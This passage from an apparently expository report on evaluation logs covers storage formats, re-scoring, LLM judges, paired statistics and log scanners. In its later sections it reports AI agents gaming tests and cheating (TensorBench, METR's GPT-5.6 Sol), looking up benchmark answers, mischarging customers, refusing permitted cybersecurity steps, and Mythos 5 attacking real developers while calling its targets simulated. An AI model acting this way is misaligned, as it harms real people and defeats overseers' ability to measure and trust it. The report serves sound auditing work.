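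HELM spreads the same kinds of information over several files. According to Batzner and colleagues, one file holds the settings, another holds every request with its prompt, references and output, and a third holds the scores for each item. A fourth file may hold totals. The LM Evaluation Harness writes a results file with the settings, totals, date and software version. It saves the individual items only when sample logging is on, in a separate file that a reader needs to recalculate or re-score anything.

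### Two formats for sharing results

Every Eval Ever has converters that turn logs from all three programs into one format. It produces a main file for each run, with a block for each of the following:

- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the figures came from a run or from a published document.
- **Model:** the model's name and the service or software that ran it.
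- **Settings:** the temperature, stopping rules and similar choices.
- **Results:** each score and how to read it. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxicity and poor if it measures success at coding.
- **Item-level data:** a link to a companion file, if there is one.

The companion file has one line per item, with the prompt, the model's output, the reference answers, the extracted answer and how the harness found it, and the score. For an agent, the line has the list of messages and tool calls instead of a single output. It can also include details such as token counts and errors. The main file can include the companion file's number of lines and its checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) so that readers can detect an incomplete or altered copy.

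Conversion can make a record more precise. A model might appear in an Inspect log as `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`, and the converter can replace that with `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` if the stored outputs contain the dated name. But conversion can also introduce mistakes. If an item from the LM Evaluation Harness has no numeric score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. If a HELM item has no exact-match score, the converter grades it by comparing the text with the reference answers, which may not be how HELM graded it. Evaluators should therefore keep the original logs as well as the converted files.

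OpenEval organises its records by item. Each entry starts with a question and then lists the responses of all the models that answered it, with each model's settings and scores. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the text that the model received. That text can differ from one harness to another, as the LLaMA case showed.

OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* gives an example entry from WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots. A user asks for answers to a list of questions, gets only one answer, and complains. The entry includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reply, the temperature of 0, the limit of 12,000 tokens, and a note that the reply ended normally. It also lists the judge, GPT-4o, with part of its checklist and the score of 0.78.

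Even this detailed example leaves gaps. It names the judge without a version date, although OpenAI has released more than one version of GPT-4o, and it doesn't include the judge's written reply. It also gives the response a log-probability of 0.0 next to an empty list of tokens. Literally, that would mean the model was completely certain of every word, so the zero is almost certainly a placeholder for a missing value. Leaving the field blank would be safer, and Every Eval Ever already has a similar rule for settings, which is to leave out unknown values instead of filling in a default.

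Every Eval Ever makes it easy to find out how somebody obtained a particular score, while OpenEval makes it easy to compare many models' answers to the same question. Every Eval Ever also accepts totals from papers without the individual responses. This has helped it collect more than 200,000 results, but readers can't recompute those totals. OpenEval is smaller in scope, but every entry includes individual responses.

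### Settings that evaluators leave out

Most published results lack the settings that a reader would need to interpret them. Batzner and colleagues measured how often records contain each field, giving equal weight to each of the 31 reporting formats in their collection:

| Field | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the error estimate | 30% |
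| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |

If every record counts equally, the share that names the platform drops to 2%, the figure IBM Research reports. This is because a few large sources dominate the collection, including the research-paper site alphaXiv, which supplies 71% of the results. Some records are right to leave the platform field blank, since it is meant for hosted models and the format has another field for software that runs on the evaluator's own machine. Others may be blank because the collectors couldn't extract the platform from a paper, even if the original researchers knew it.

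These gaps limit what a reader can conclude when two scores differ. Without the temperature, she can't tell how much two runs should differ by chance, or, without the token limit, whether a low score might come from answers that were cut off.

In guidance published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment. It also asks them to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings. It warns that future readers may not be able to interpret the logs without this information.

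The guidance also recommends recording details that a harness may not collect automatically. Evaluators should label each run as debugging, development or a final test, note whether the model's safeguards were on, and record which settings they tried and rejected. Otherwise, a reader who finds five logs for one benchmark can't tell whether the published score came from a planned test or the best of five attempts. The guidance only partly covers agents, and it doesn't specify which records an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

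### How much space the records take

Question-and-answer records are small. For a cost estimate, Batzner and colleagues assume a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about half a megabyte. Adding five solved examples to every prompt and a few labels to every item brings the total to a few megabytes. If the model reasons at length and writes 5,000 tokens per answer, the outputs take about 20 megabytes. The whole Every Eval Ever collection has approximately 230,000 results. At half a megabyte each, they would take about 115 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

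Saving the log-probability of each answer option takes very little space, but saving the probability of every token the model could have written takes much more. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each, every position takes 200 kilobytes, so the 20,000 output tokens in that small benchmark would take 4 gigabytes.

Agent logs are far larger than question-and-answer records. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, ten times, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The 400 attempts could therefore have used at most a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text. The amount of distinct text was probably much smaller, because some attempts would have finished early and token counts often include the same text many times.

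The repetition comes from the way agents work. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold usually sends it the whole conversation so far at every step. A simple log saves the full input of each call. If every step adds s tokens, the log of an attempt with N steps contains

s + 2s + 3s + … + Ns = s × N(N + 1) / 2

tokens, which grows roughly with the square of N. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, or 8 kilobytes. An attempt with 100 steps produces 0.8 megabytes of distinct text, but the simple log takes up 40 megabytes. With 1,000 steps, there are 8 megabytes of distinct text and 4 gigabytes of log. Making the attempt ten times as long has made the log a hundred times as large.

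Deduplication fixes this by storing each message once and using a short reference wherever it appears again, so the amount of stored text grows in proportion to the number of steps. Inspect added this in version 0.3.206, together with a better compression method. UK AISI reports that the two changes cut logs of typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their size, with much greater savings on longer tasks. The typical saving is smaller than in the 100-step example, probably because Inspect's standard format was already compressed and stored some large blocks only once. Logs in that format are typically an eighth the size of plain text, but can still reach several gigabytes.

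Deduplication loses no information as long as the reader's software can follow the references. Saving only the final conversation would take even less space, but some scaffolds shorten or summarise the history when it gets too long, so the final version may not match what the model saw at an earlier step. The log needs to show which messages went into each call. Leaving out images also saves space, and Inspect has a setting for it, but nobody could then re-grade an answer about a picture without finding the original file.

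## How are stored outputs scored again, and how far do scores move?

An evaluator who has saved a model's outputs can score them again with a different grading rule. In one case below, this changed the score by nearly 78 percentage points.

### Scoring a log with Inspect

Suppose an evaluator has put some arithmetic questions in a file called `sums.py`. With Inspect, three commands generate the answers, score them and add a second grader's marks (real log names are longer):

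```
inspect eval sums.py --model openai/gpt-4o --no-score
inspect score logs/sums.eval
inspect score logs/sums-scored.eval --scorer new_rule.py --action append
```

The first command writes a log that contains the outputs but no scores or totals. The second applies the scorer that the task specifies and, by default, saves the result in a new file ending in `-scored`, leaving the original log unchanged. The third adds a second scorer's scores to the file that holds the first set, so the evaluator can list the items on which the two scorers disagree and read only those.

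Each scoring command also computes the totals, and a `--metric` option selects a different method. According to UK AISI, an appended scorer computes totals with its own method rather than the original one. It therefore works even when the auditor lacks the software that produced the first totals.

Scoring someone else's log carries a security risk. UK AISI warns in its reference page for the *inspect score* command that scoring runs code named in the log and uses the model endpoint recorded there, so people should score only logs they trust. A malicious log could run a program on the auditor's computer or send the stored text to a stranger's server. If the auditor names her own scorer, Inspect no longer loads the task file, but it still uses the log's models unless she overrides those too. She would be safer scoring a log from an unknown source on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

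*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, which also feeds stored outputs through its normal scoring process as if a model had just written them. It computes a fingerprint from the model, data, metrics and settings, so each way of scoring the same outputs gets its own fingerprint. Different fingerprints show that two scores came from different set-ups, but scores with the same fingerprint may still differ.

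### Answers that the extractor missed

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader for a set of 1,324 hard mathematics problems on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The old grader looked for a fixed closing sentence that many models didn't write. It also made mistakes after finding an answer, such as reading the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and treating 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

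Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports new scores for all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard. With the new grader, Math-Verify, the average model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a typeset box that the old grader couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, but the top four kept their places.

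Hugging Face calls this a re-evaluation and doesn't say whether it graded stored answers or generated new ones. New answers would add some random variation to each model's change in score, but very little to the average change over thousands of models.

The maintainers did reuse stored answers for an earlier correction to the same test. After Meta helped them find a parsing fault, they repeated only the extraction and the averaging, but forgot to update the published item-level files. MaziyarPanahi then pointed out in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the model scored 0.31 on the leaderboard but much lower in the files. Anyone recalculating the score from those files would have wrongly concluded that the leaderboard had inflated it.

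*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger effect, this time on outputs that definitely stayed the same. Qwen3-8B answered 500 mathematics problems eight times each. The prompt told it to finish with a line beginning "Answer:", but its training had taught it to put the answer in a box. The post scored the 4,000 responses under three rules, then did the same for a version of the model trained to reason more briefly:

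| Scoring rule | Original model | Trained for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Find "Answer:" and compare the text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also accept a boxed answer, and compare the text | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Use Math-Verify, which compares the mathematics | 96.35% | 93.00% |

For the original model, accepting boxed answers added 59.6 points. Math-Verify added another 18.2, mostly by treating equal expressions such as 2√2 and √8 as matches. On the 2024 AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number, switching from text comparison to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points. The size of a grading error on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its size on another.

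The two columns also show how a grader can distort a comparison between models. The extra training appears to raise accuracy by 66 points under the first rule and to lower it by more than 3 under the third. Much of that apparent loss is also an extraction fault, because the trained model often writes a plain "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify misses some of these answers, particularly words and letters. A fourth rule that accepts both formats brings the trained model to about 96.2%, within a point of the original. A fair comparison requires using the same rule for every model and choosing one that doesn't favor any model's format.

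### Wrong reference answers

In a question-and-answer benchmark, an evaluator can correct a wrong reference answer and rerun the matching rule on every model's stored responses. Some scores may fall, because a model that gave the same wrong answer as the original reference will lose its point.

Correcting an agent benchmark is harder. τ-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents on 50 tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues first searched stored logs from 13 agents for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then ran two LLM judges on the logs and reference answers, and checked every task by hand.

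They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. A new answer key would not have fixed all of these, because the ambiguous instructions had already affected the conversations.

The researchers therefore excluded the 25 tasks and recalculated. The average chance of an agent passing a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the faulty and sound tasks were equal in number, the original score must lie halfway between the scores for the two groups:

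(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6

Agents consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so even a perfect agent would probably have scored little more than 50%.

People don't always agree on which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5, one of the LLM judges, flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

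### Faulty graders and disputed rules

A grader can also be wrong when the reference answer is right. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025, which they trace to posts on X. In the first, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, found a bug in the scoring of HCAST, its collection of software tasks. The bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

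The second case, from a post by their co-author Sayash Kapoor, concerns CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and so underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues don't say whether the two figures are percentage points or proportions of the score.

A grader that accepts only a narrow range of results can fail correct code, because correct code can give slightly different numbers each time. If the reference result is 0.842 and the grader accepts anything from 0.840 to 0.844, an agent that runs the right analysis and gets 0.846 fails. An evaluator who saved that number can widen the range and grade it again without rerunning the agent.

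Other repairs need new runs. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The removals and updates were generally for confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. Thirteen of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a person needs, so for those METR could have refitted the curve to its old results. The other 40 changed the task's definition, so the old outputs may not be valid attempts at the new version. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

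Sometimes the grader works as intended and the dispute is over what should count as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World gives the figures:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
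|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, so the confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two higher figures can't be treated as precise estimates.

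### What LLM judges cost and how much they disagree

Unlike a matching rule, an LLM judge charges for every reading, may change its verdict, and can disappear when its provider retires it.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) has 199 programming tasks. An agent passes a task if the project's existing tests and any tests the agent added all succeed, so it could improve its chances by writing tests that check nothing. Yan and Kjolstad used two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to look for such tests in all 1,393 stored runs from seven agents.

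The judges checked for four signs of gaming: new tests that ignore the requested feature, weakened old tests, changes with no real code in them, and new tests that pass whatever the program does. They did not assess whether the program was correct. The audit took about 2,800 judge calls and did not require running any agents again. It cost about $650, or $0.23 per judgment and $0.47 per run.

The two judges gave the same overall verdict on about 81% of runs, which sounds better than it is because most runs were clean. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

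κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Yan and Kjolstad report a kappa of 0.367, which implies that the judges would agree on about 71% of runs by chance. The judges agreed 95.5% of the time on the runs of Codex 5.5, a very clean agent, but kappa was only 0.167.

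This disagreement leaves some of the audit's results uncertain. For five agents, a verdict counted only if both judges gave it. The other two agents used the same models as the judges, so the judge from the other company decided. The judges agreed on only 112 of Gemini 3.1's 199 runs and found serious gaming in about six of them (5.4%). The true share among all 199 could be as low as 3%, or much higher if many of the 87 unresolved runs were also gamed.

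Judges can disagree about simpler questions too. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether a task was faulty in 40 of 50 cases, a kappa of about 0.54. The two human teams agreed on 41, a kappa of 0.64. Fifty tasks are too few to be sure that the models are less consistent with each other than the human teams are.

An auditor may not be able to reproduce a judge's judgments exactly. Yan and Kjolstad set the temperature to zero and called the judges deterministic, but a hosted model's output can still vary at that setting. They also found that the providers offered no dated versions of the model names they used, so a later auditor who requests the same name may get a different model. Their software stores each judgment and reuses it if the prompt hasn't changed, which makes a repeat audit free and exact but produces no new judgments.

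Scores also depend on how unreadable verdicts are handled. Suppose a judge marks 60 answers right and 30 wrong, and gives unreadable verdicts on 10 more. Counting those 10 as failures gives a score of 60%, while leaving them out gives 66.7%. AuditKIT leaves them out and reports how many there were. The count matters because the judge may fail more often on long or difficult answers, in which case leaving them out makes the model look better than it is.

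Judging can still be much cheaper than a new run. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a judge needs to read the whole trajectory only a few times, while the agent rereads the trajectory so far at every step. If an attempt has 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the judge processes 200,000 tokens in one pass, and the agent processes about 10.1 million over the attempt. They acknowledge the objection that repeated passes over million-token trajectories can become too expensive, and that an evaluator on a fixed budget might learn more from extra tasks or trials.

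Rescoring with code is cheaper. TensorBench includes the saved text of every test run, so a script can apply a new pass rule to that text without running an agent, a judge or the test environment.

### Faults that a new grader can't repair

A new grader can't correct for a bad prompt or a truncated answer. In the Qwen3 case, a flexible rule can accept both answer formats, but it can't show how the model would have done if it had been prompted to box its answer.

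The same goes for a broken environment. In one τ-Bench task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. The evaluator can repair the tool and run the agent again, or exclude the task. Excluding tasks gives chance more influence on the total, because with 25 tasks left instead of 50, each one is worth 4 points instead of 2.

### Reducing bias in a correction

People tend to look for grading faults when a score seems too low. Hugging Face found its problem while inspecting Qwen models that had scored far below their developers' figures. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents nearly always failed, and told their judges to skip every run that the benchmark had marked as a success. A search like this can't find wrong answers that were marked correct. The Math-Verify, HCAST, CORE-Bench and τ-Bench corrections all raised scores. These corrections may be right,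 but they don't show that graders are usually too strict.

An evaluator who tries several graders and reports the most favourable result will also exaggerate a model's lead. Suppose two models are equally good, and five graders independently measure the gap between the models, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Reporting the result that most favours the first model would give it an average lead of about 1.2 points.

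The best protection is to settle on the grading rule before generating any outputs. If a fault appears later, the evaluator can write the new rule using some of the outputs and test it on the rest. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing an automated grader with human labels on logs not used to develop it, and reporting its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The human-labeled sample should include answers that the old grader marked correct, because an overly permissive rule also raises scores.

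The evaluator should then apply the new rule to every model and keep the old marks. Publishing both totals, with the number of items that changed in each direction, lets readers judge the correction. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also recommends reporting the prompt, the extraction rule, the method of comparing answers and the software version. The item-level files need updating at the same time as the totals, as the Llama-3.1 case shows.

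Some decisions will still need human judgment. At METR, language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them before finalizing the scores. When the choice of rule changes the conclusion, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator can publish the result under each rule.

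## What can an auditor learn from stored outputs?

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a score even when every answer was graded correctly. If the records are genuine, an auditor with item-level data can check whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce, and whether some questions are faulty. With full outputs and trajectories, she can also see how a model got its answers and what else it did along the way.

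### Is one model really better than another?

Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and model B scores 78%. An auditor who has only the totals has to treat them as two independent samples. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 2-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time, so the totals are weak evidence that A is better.

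But both models answered the same items, and the item-level data might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 750 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 170 |

The models got the same result on 920 items, so the whole gap comes from the other 80. If they were equally good, each would win about 40 of those on average. A won 50 and B won 30, a lead of 20 items. The standard error of that lead is √80, or about 8.9 items, so the lead is about 2.2 standard errors. Between equally good models, a lead at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, needs no new inference.

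The auditor could not have worked this out from the totals. If A had correctly answered every item that B did, plus 20 more, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors. If the two models had never failed the same item, they would have disagreed on 420 items and the gap would be 1.0 standard errors. The test also assumes that the items are independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger if, for example, the benchmark has ten questions about each passage.

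### Claims that two models are equivalent

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run, and then report that the loss in accuracy is negligible. To support that claim, a developer has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the true gap is smaller. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real one.

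Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many items this takes:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when they are equally accurate. On MMLU, compressed models and their originals typically disagree on 14% of items, so confirming equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 items. Without item-level data, it would take 7,727. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples both numbers.

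Singh then looked for this evidence behind 17 published claims of equivalence, taken from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documents. One claim turned out not to meet the audit's entry rule. None of the other 16 sources had set a margin in advance, and none had released the item outputs for the tasks its claim was about, though three had released outputs for other tasks. As a result, no outsider could run the paired test on any of the 16 claims.

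The audit doesn't show that the claims are false. Five of the 16 sources reported too little for even a rough calculation. Of the other 11, ten had used enough items for a 2-point margin, assuming typical rates of disagreement, and the eleventh was borderline. Singh's count of undersized evaluations went from one to five, then four, then back to one as the interpretation of the audit's rules changed. The finding about missing outputs doesn't depend on how the rules are interpreted, but 16 sources are too few to estimate how often outputs are missing.

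Where item-level data are public, an auditor can find many changed answers even when two models have equal scores. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 MMLU questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so the results differed on about a third of the questions. That case isn't typical, because it involved an older model that a volunteer had compressed.

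Stored outputs from one compressed copy of a model also can't show how another copy would have done. The compression methods that Singh tested use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed four models with two methods, repeated this with five different samples, and tested the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method did better depended on the sample.

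### Finding faulty questions

An auditor who has many models' answers to the same items can test the items themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses two measures from educational testing theory. An item's difficulty is models' average score on it. Its discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. On a good item, strong models do better than weak ones. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had discrimination that was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them.

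A negative value is a reason to read the question, but it doesn't prove the question is faulty. The reference answer could be wrong, in which case strong models would lose the point for answering correctly. The wording could also be ambiguous, or the question could require a skill that the rest of the test hardly covers.

The paper compares 567 MMLU items, answered by 66 older models, with 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, answered by 72 newer ones. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, as its designers intended. But some low-discrimination items remained despite expert review, and many items were very easy for the newer models. The comparison isn't perfect because different models took the two tests.

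Item-level data can also show that a benchmark partly measures something it isn't meant to. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, checks simple deduction. A typical question states that cats are afraid of wolves and that Tom is a cat, then asks what Tom is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models got them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, 326 of the 332 "wolf" items into another, and almost all the "mouse" and "cat" items into a third. If only deduction mattered, the groups should have had little to do with the answers.

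The likely explanation is that models differ in which animal they tend to name. A model that favours "wolf" gains points on the wolf questions without deducing the answer. The average score can't reveal this, and reading the questions one at a time probably wouldn't either.

### What agents did to earn their scores

An agent's score is even further from what a buyer or regulator wants to know. Kirgis and colleagues describe three ways it can mislead. First, the score may not reflect the agent's ability, because the agent found a shortcut or a missing tool held it back. Second, the ability may not carry over to real use. They cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. Third, the score may not show unsafe actions. A coding agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting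 part of the project.

Their study of τ-Bench Airline illustrates the first two problems. Faulty tasks had made the agents look less able than they were. The researchers then used the 25 sound tasks to examine how the agents would handle pushy customers. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the airline's policy forbids. An LLM judge looked for conversations in which the agent gave in to a customer pressing for an exception, for example by granting an improper refund or upgrade.

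Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of tasks five times in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline would want to know this before choosing between them, and the pass rate doesn't show it. Thirteen tasks with a simulated customer are weak evidence of how either agent would treat real people, but they suggest what to test next.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks. They published all the logs and used language models to search those from four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents in the HAL logs also charged or refunded customers more than twice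 the correct amount.

The logs also explained some low scores. Agents on AssistantBench, a test of web research, are told not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was enough. It got no credit in those cases, although the logs show that it could do the research.

HAL's researchers also found data leakage in one of their own scaffolds for the airline benchmark through automated log analysis. Data leakage generally means that information from the test has reached the system being tested. They found the leak only after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the scaffold from their analysis because the leak had invalidated the results. A leak can raise scores, and a high score alone gives people little reason to look for one.

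### Refusals in a cybersecurity test

Dubois and colleagues used the Cybench challenges to measure how well models could hack, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway through. Such an agent fails the challenge just like one that tried everything, so an evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, when it may only have been unwilling to use it. That would be a bad mistake in a safety test, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

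The researchers first searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. They then built a scanner, which is any automated tool that looks for a pattern in logs. Theirs used a language model to read each log and assign one of four labels:

- **No refusal:** the agent makes an honest attempt.
- **Partial refusal:** it refuses at some point but still makes real progress.
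- **Indirect refusal:** it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- **Critical refusal:** it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The scanner had to read the whole log because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the attempt, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to make the grading task clearer.

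A researcher labeled 400 samples by hand, using four labels, and the scanner's label matched the researcher's on 99.0% of them. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, the scanner's F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

These figures may be slightly too favorable, because only one person supplied the labels and the team changed the definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the validation results. The new definition includes agents that give up and claim that the challenge is impossible, but some of those claims may be correct because the challenge itself is faulty.

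Only new runs could show what the agents would have scored without refusing, but the logs at least show which attempts to repeat.

### How reliable are automated scanners?

Scanners do less well when the question calls for more judgment. The search for faulty τ-Bench tasks is an example, with Kirgis and colleagues' own list of 25 as the standard:

| Checker | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
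|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% | 0.82 |

The two models missed only one or two of the faulty tasks but raised many false alarms, so they are more useful for deciding what a person should read than for making the final decision.

False alarms become a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 40 out of 40,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a scanner catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 38 real cases and about 400 transcripts without misconduct, so only about 9% of its flags will be right. Kirgis and colleagues recommend accepting this when the aim is to find rare incidents, because people can read the 438 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms. Missing a case is worse, since nobody will look at that transcript again.

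To estimate how many cases a scanner misses, an auditor has to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. If she reads 300 of them at random and finds no missed cases, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. In a collection of 40,000 transcripts, there could still be almost 400 missed cases.

Dubois and colleagues note that scanners based on language models can also report things that aren't in the log, overlook things in the middle of a long one, or favour long answers and answers from similar models. Making the scanner cite the lines that support its verdict helps with the first problem, and giving it the log in smaller pieces helps with the second. The people who supply the correct labels should ideally not see the scanner's verdicts first. If the evaluator changes the model behind the scanner, they have to repeat the checks. Researchers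 still don't know how large a validation set should be or how much a scanner's verdicts vary when it reads the same log twice.

An accurate scanner can find the behaviour, but the auditor still has to work out whether it affected the score. If agents take a forbidden shortcut only in attempts they fail anyway, the shortcut hasn't inflated the score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often the behaviour appears in successful and failed attempts before drawing any conclusion. They also warn against claiming, without an experiment, that a behaviour caused success or failure.

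### What transcripts added after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026), the institute runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what the models can do. In the worst case in the report, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

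With records of the runs, investigators could find out how often this had happened. The institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as reporting 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Because the institute had kept about 40,000 older transcripts, it could also scan them for similar behaviour that it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

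Anthropic ran a larger search after four separate incidents in which a faulty set-up connected Claude to the open internet during tests meant to be offline. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known cases is a useful check on a scanner, but the sample is small. A scanner that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot.

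The institute needed new runs for its October investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, because a transcript shows what a model did in one situation but not what it would have done in a slightly different one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of the original test and studied how models acted and reasoned in them. They also asked the models directly about what the test allowed.

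As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They could compare the simulations with the pattern in the original incident, but the evidence about its causes came mainly from the experiments.

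Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its target is simulated, which an auditor reading the logs might otherwise accept as an excuse. They also expect invalid justifications like this one to make monitoring harder.

### Would better benchmarks make log reading unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that log analysis treats a symptom of poor evaluation design, and that people could trust the scores without reading logs if designers wrote clear tasks, supplied working tools and removed shortcuts.

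In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks without looking at any runs. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked 56 of these reports and found 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. This suggests that designers could catch many faults before anyone pays to run a model.

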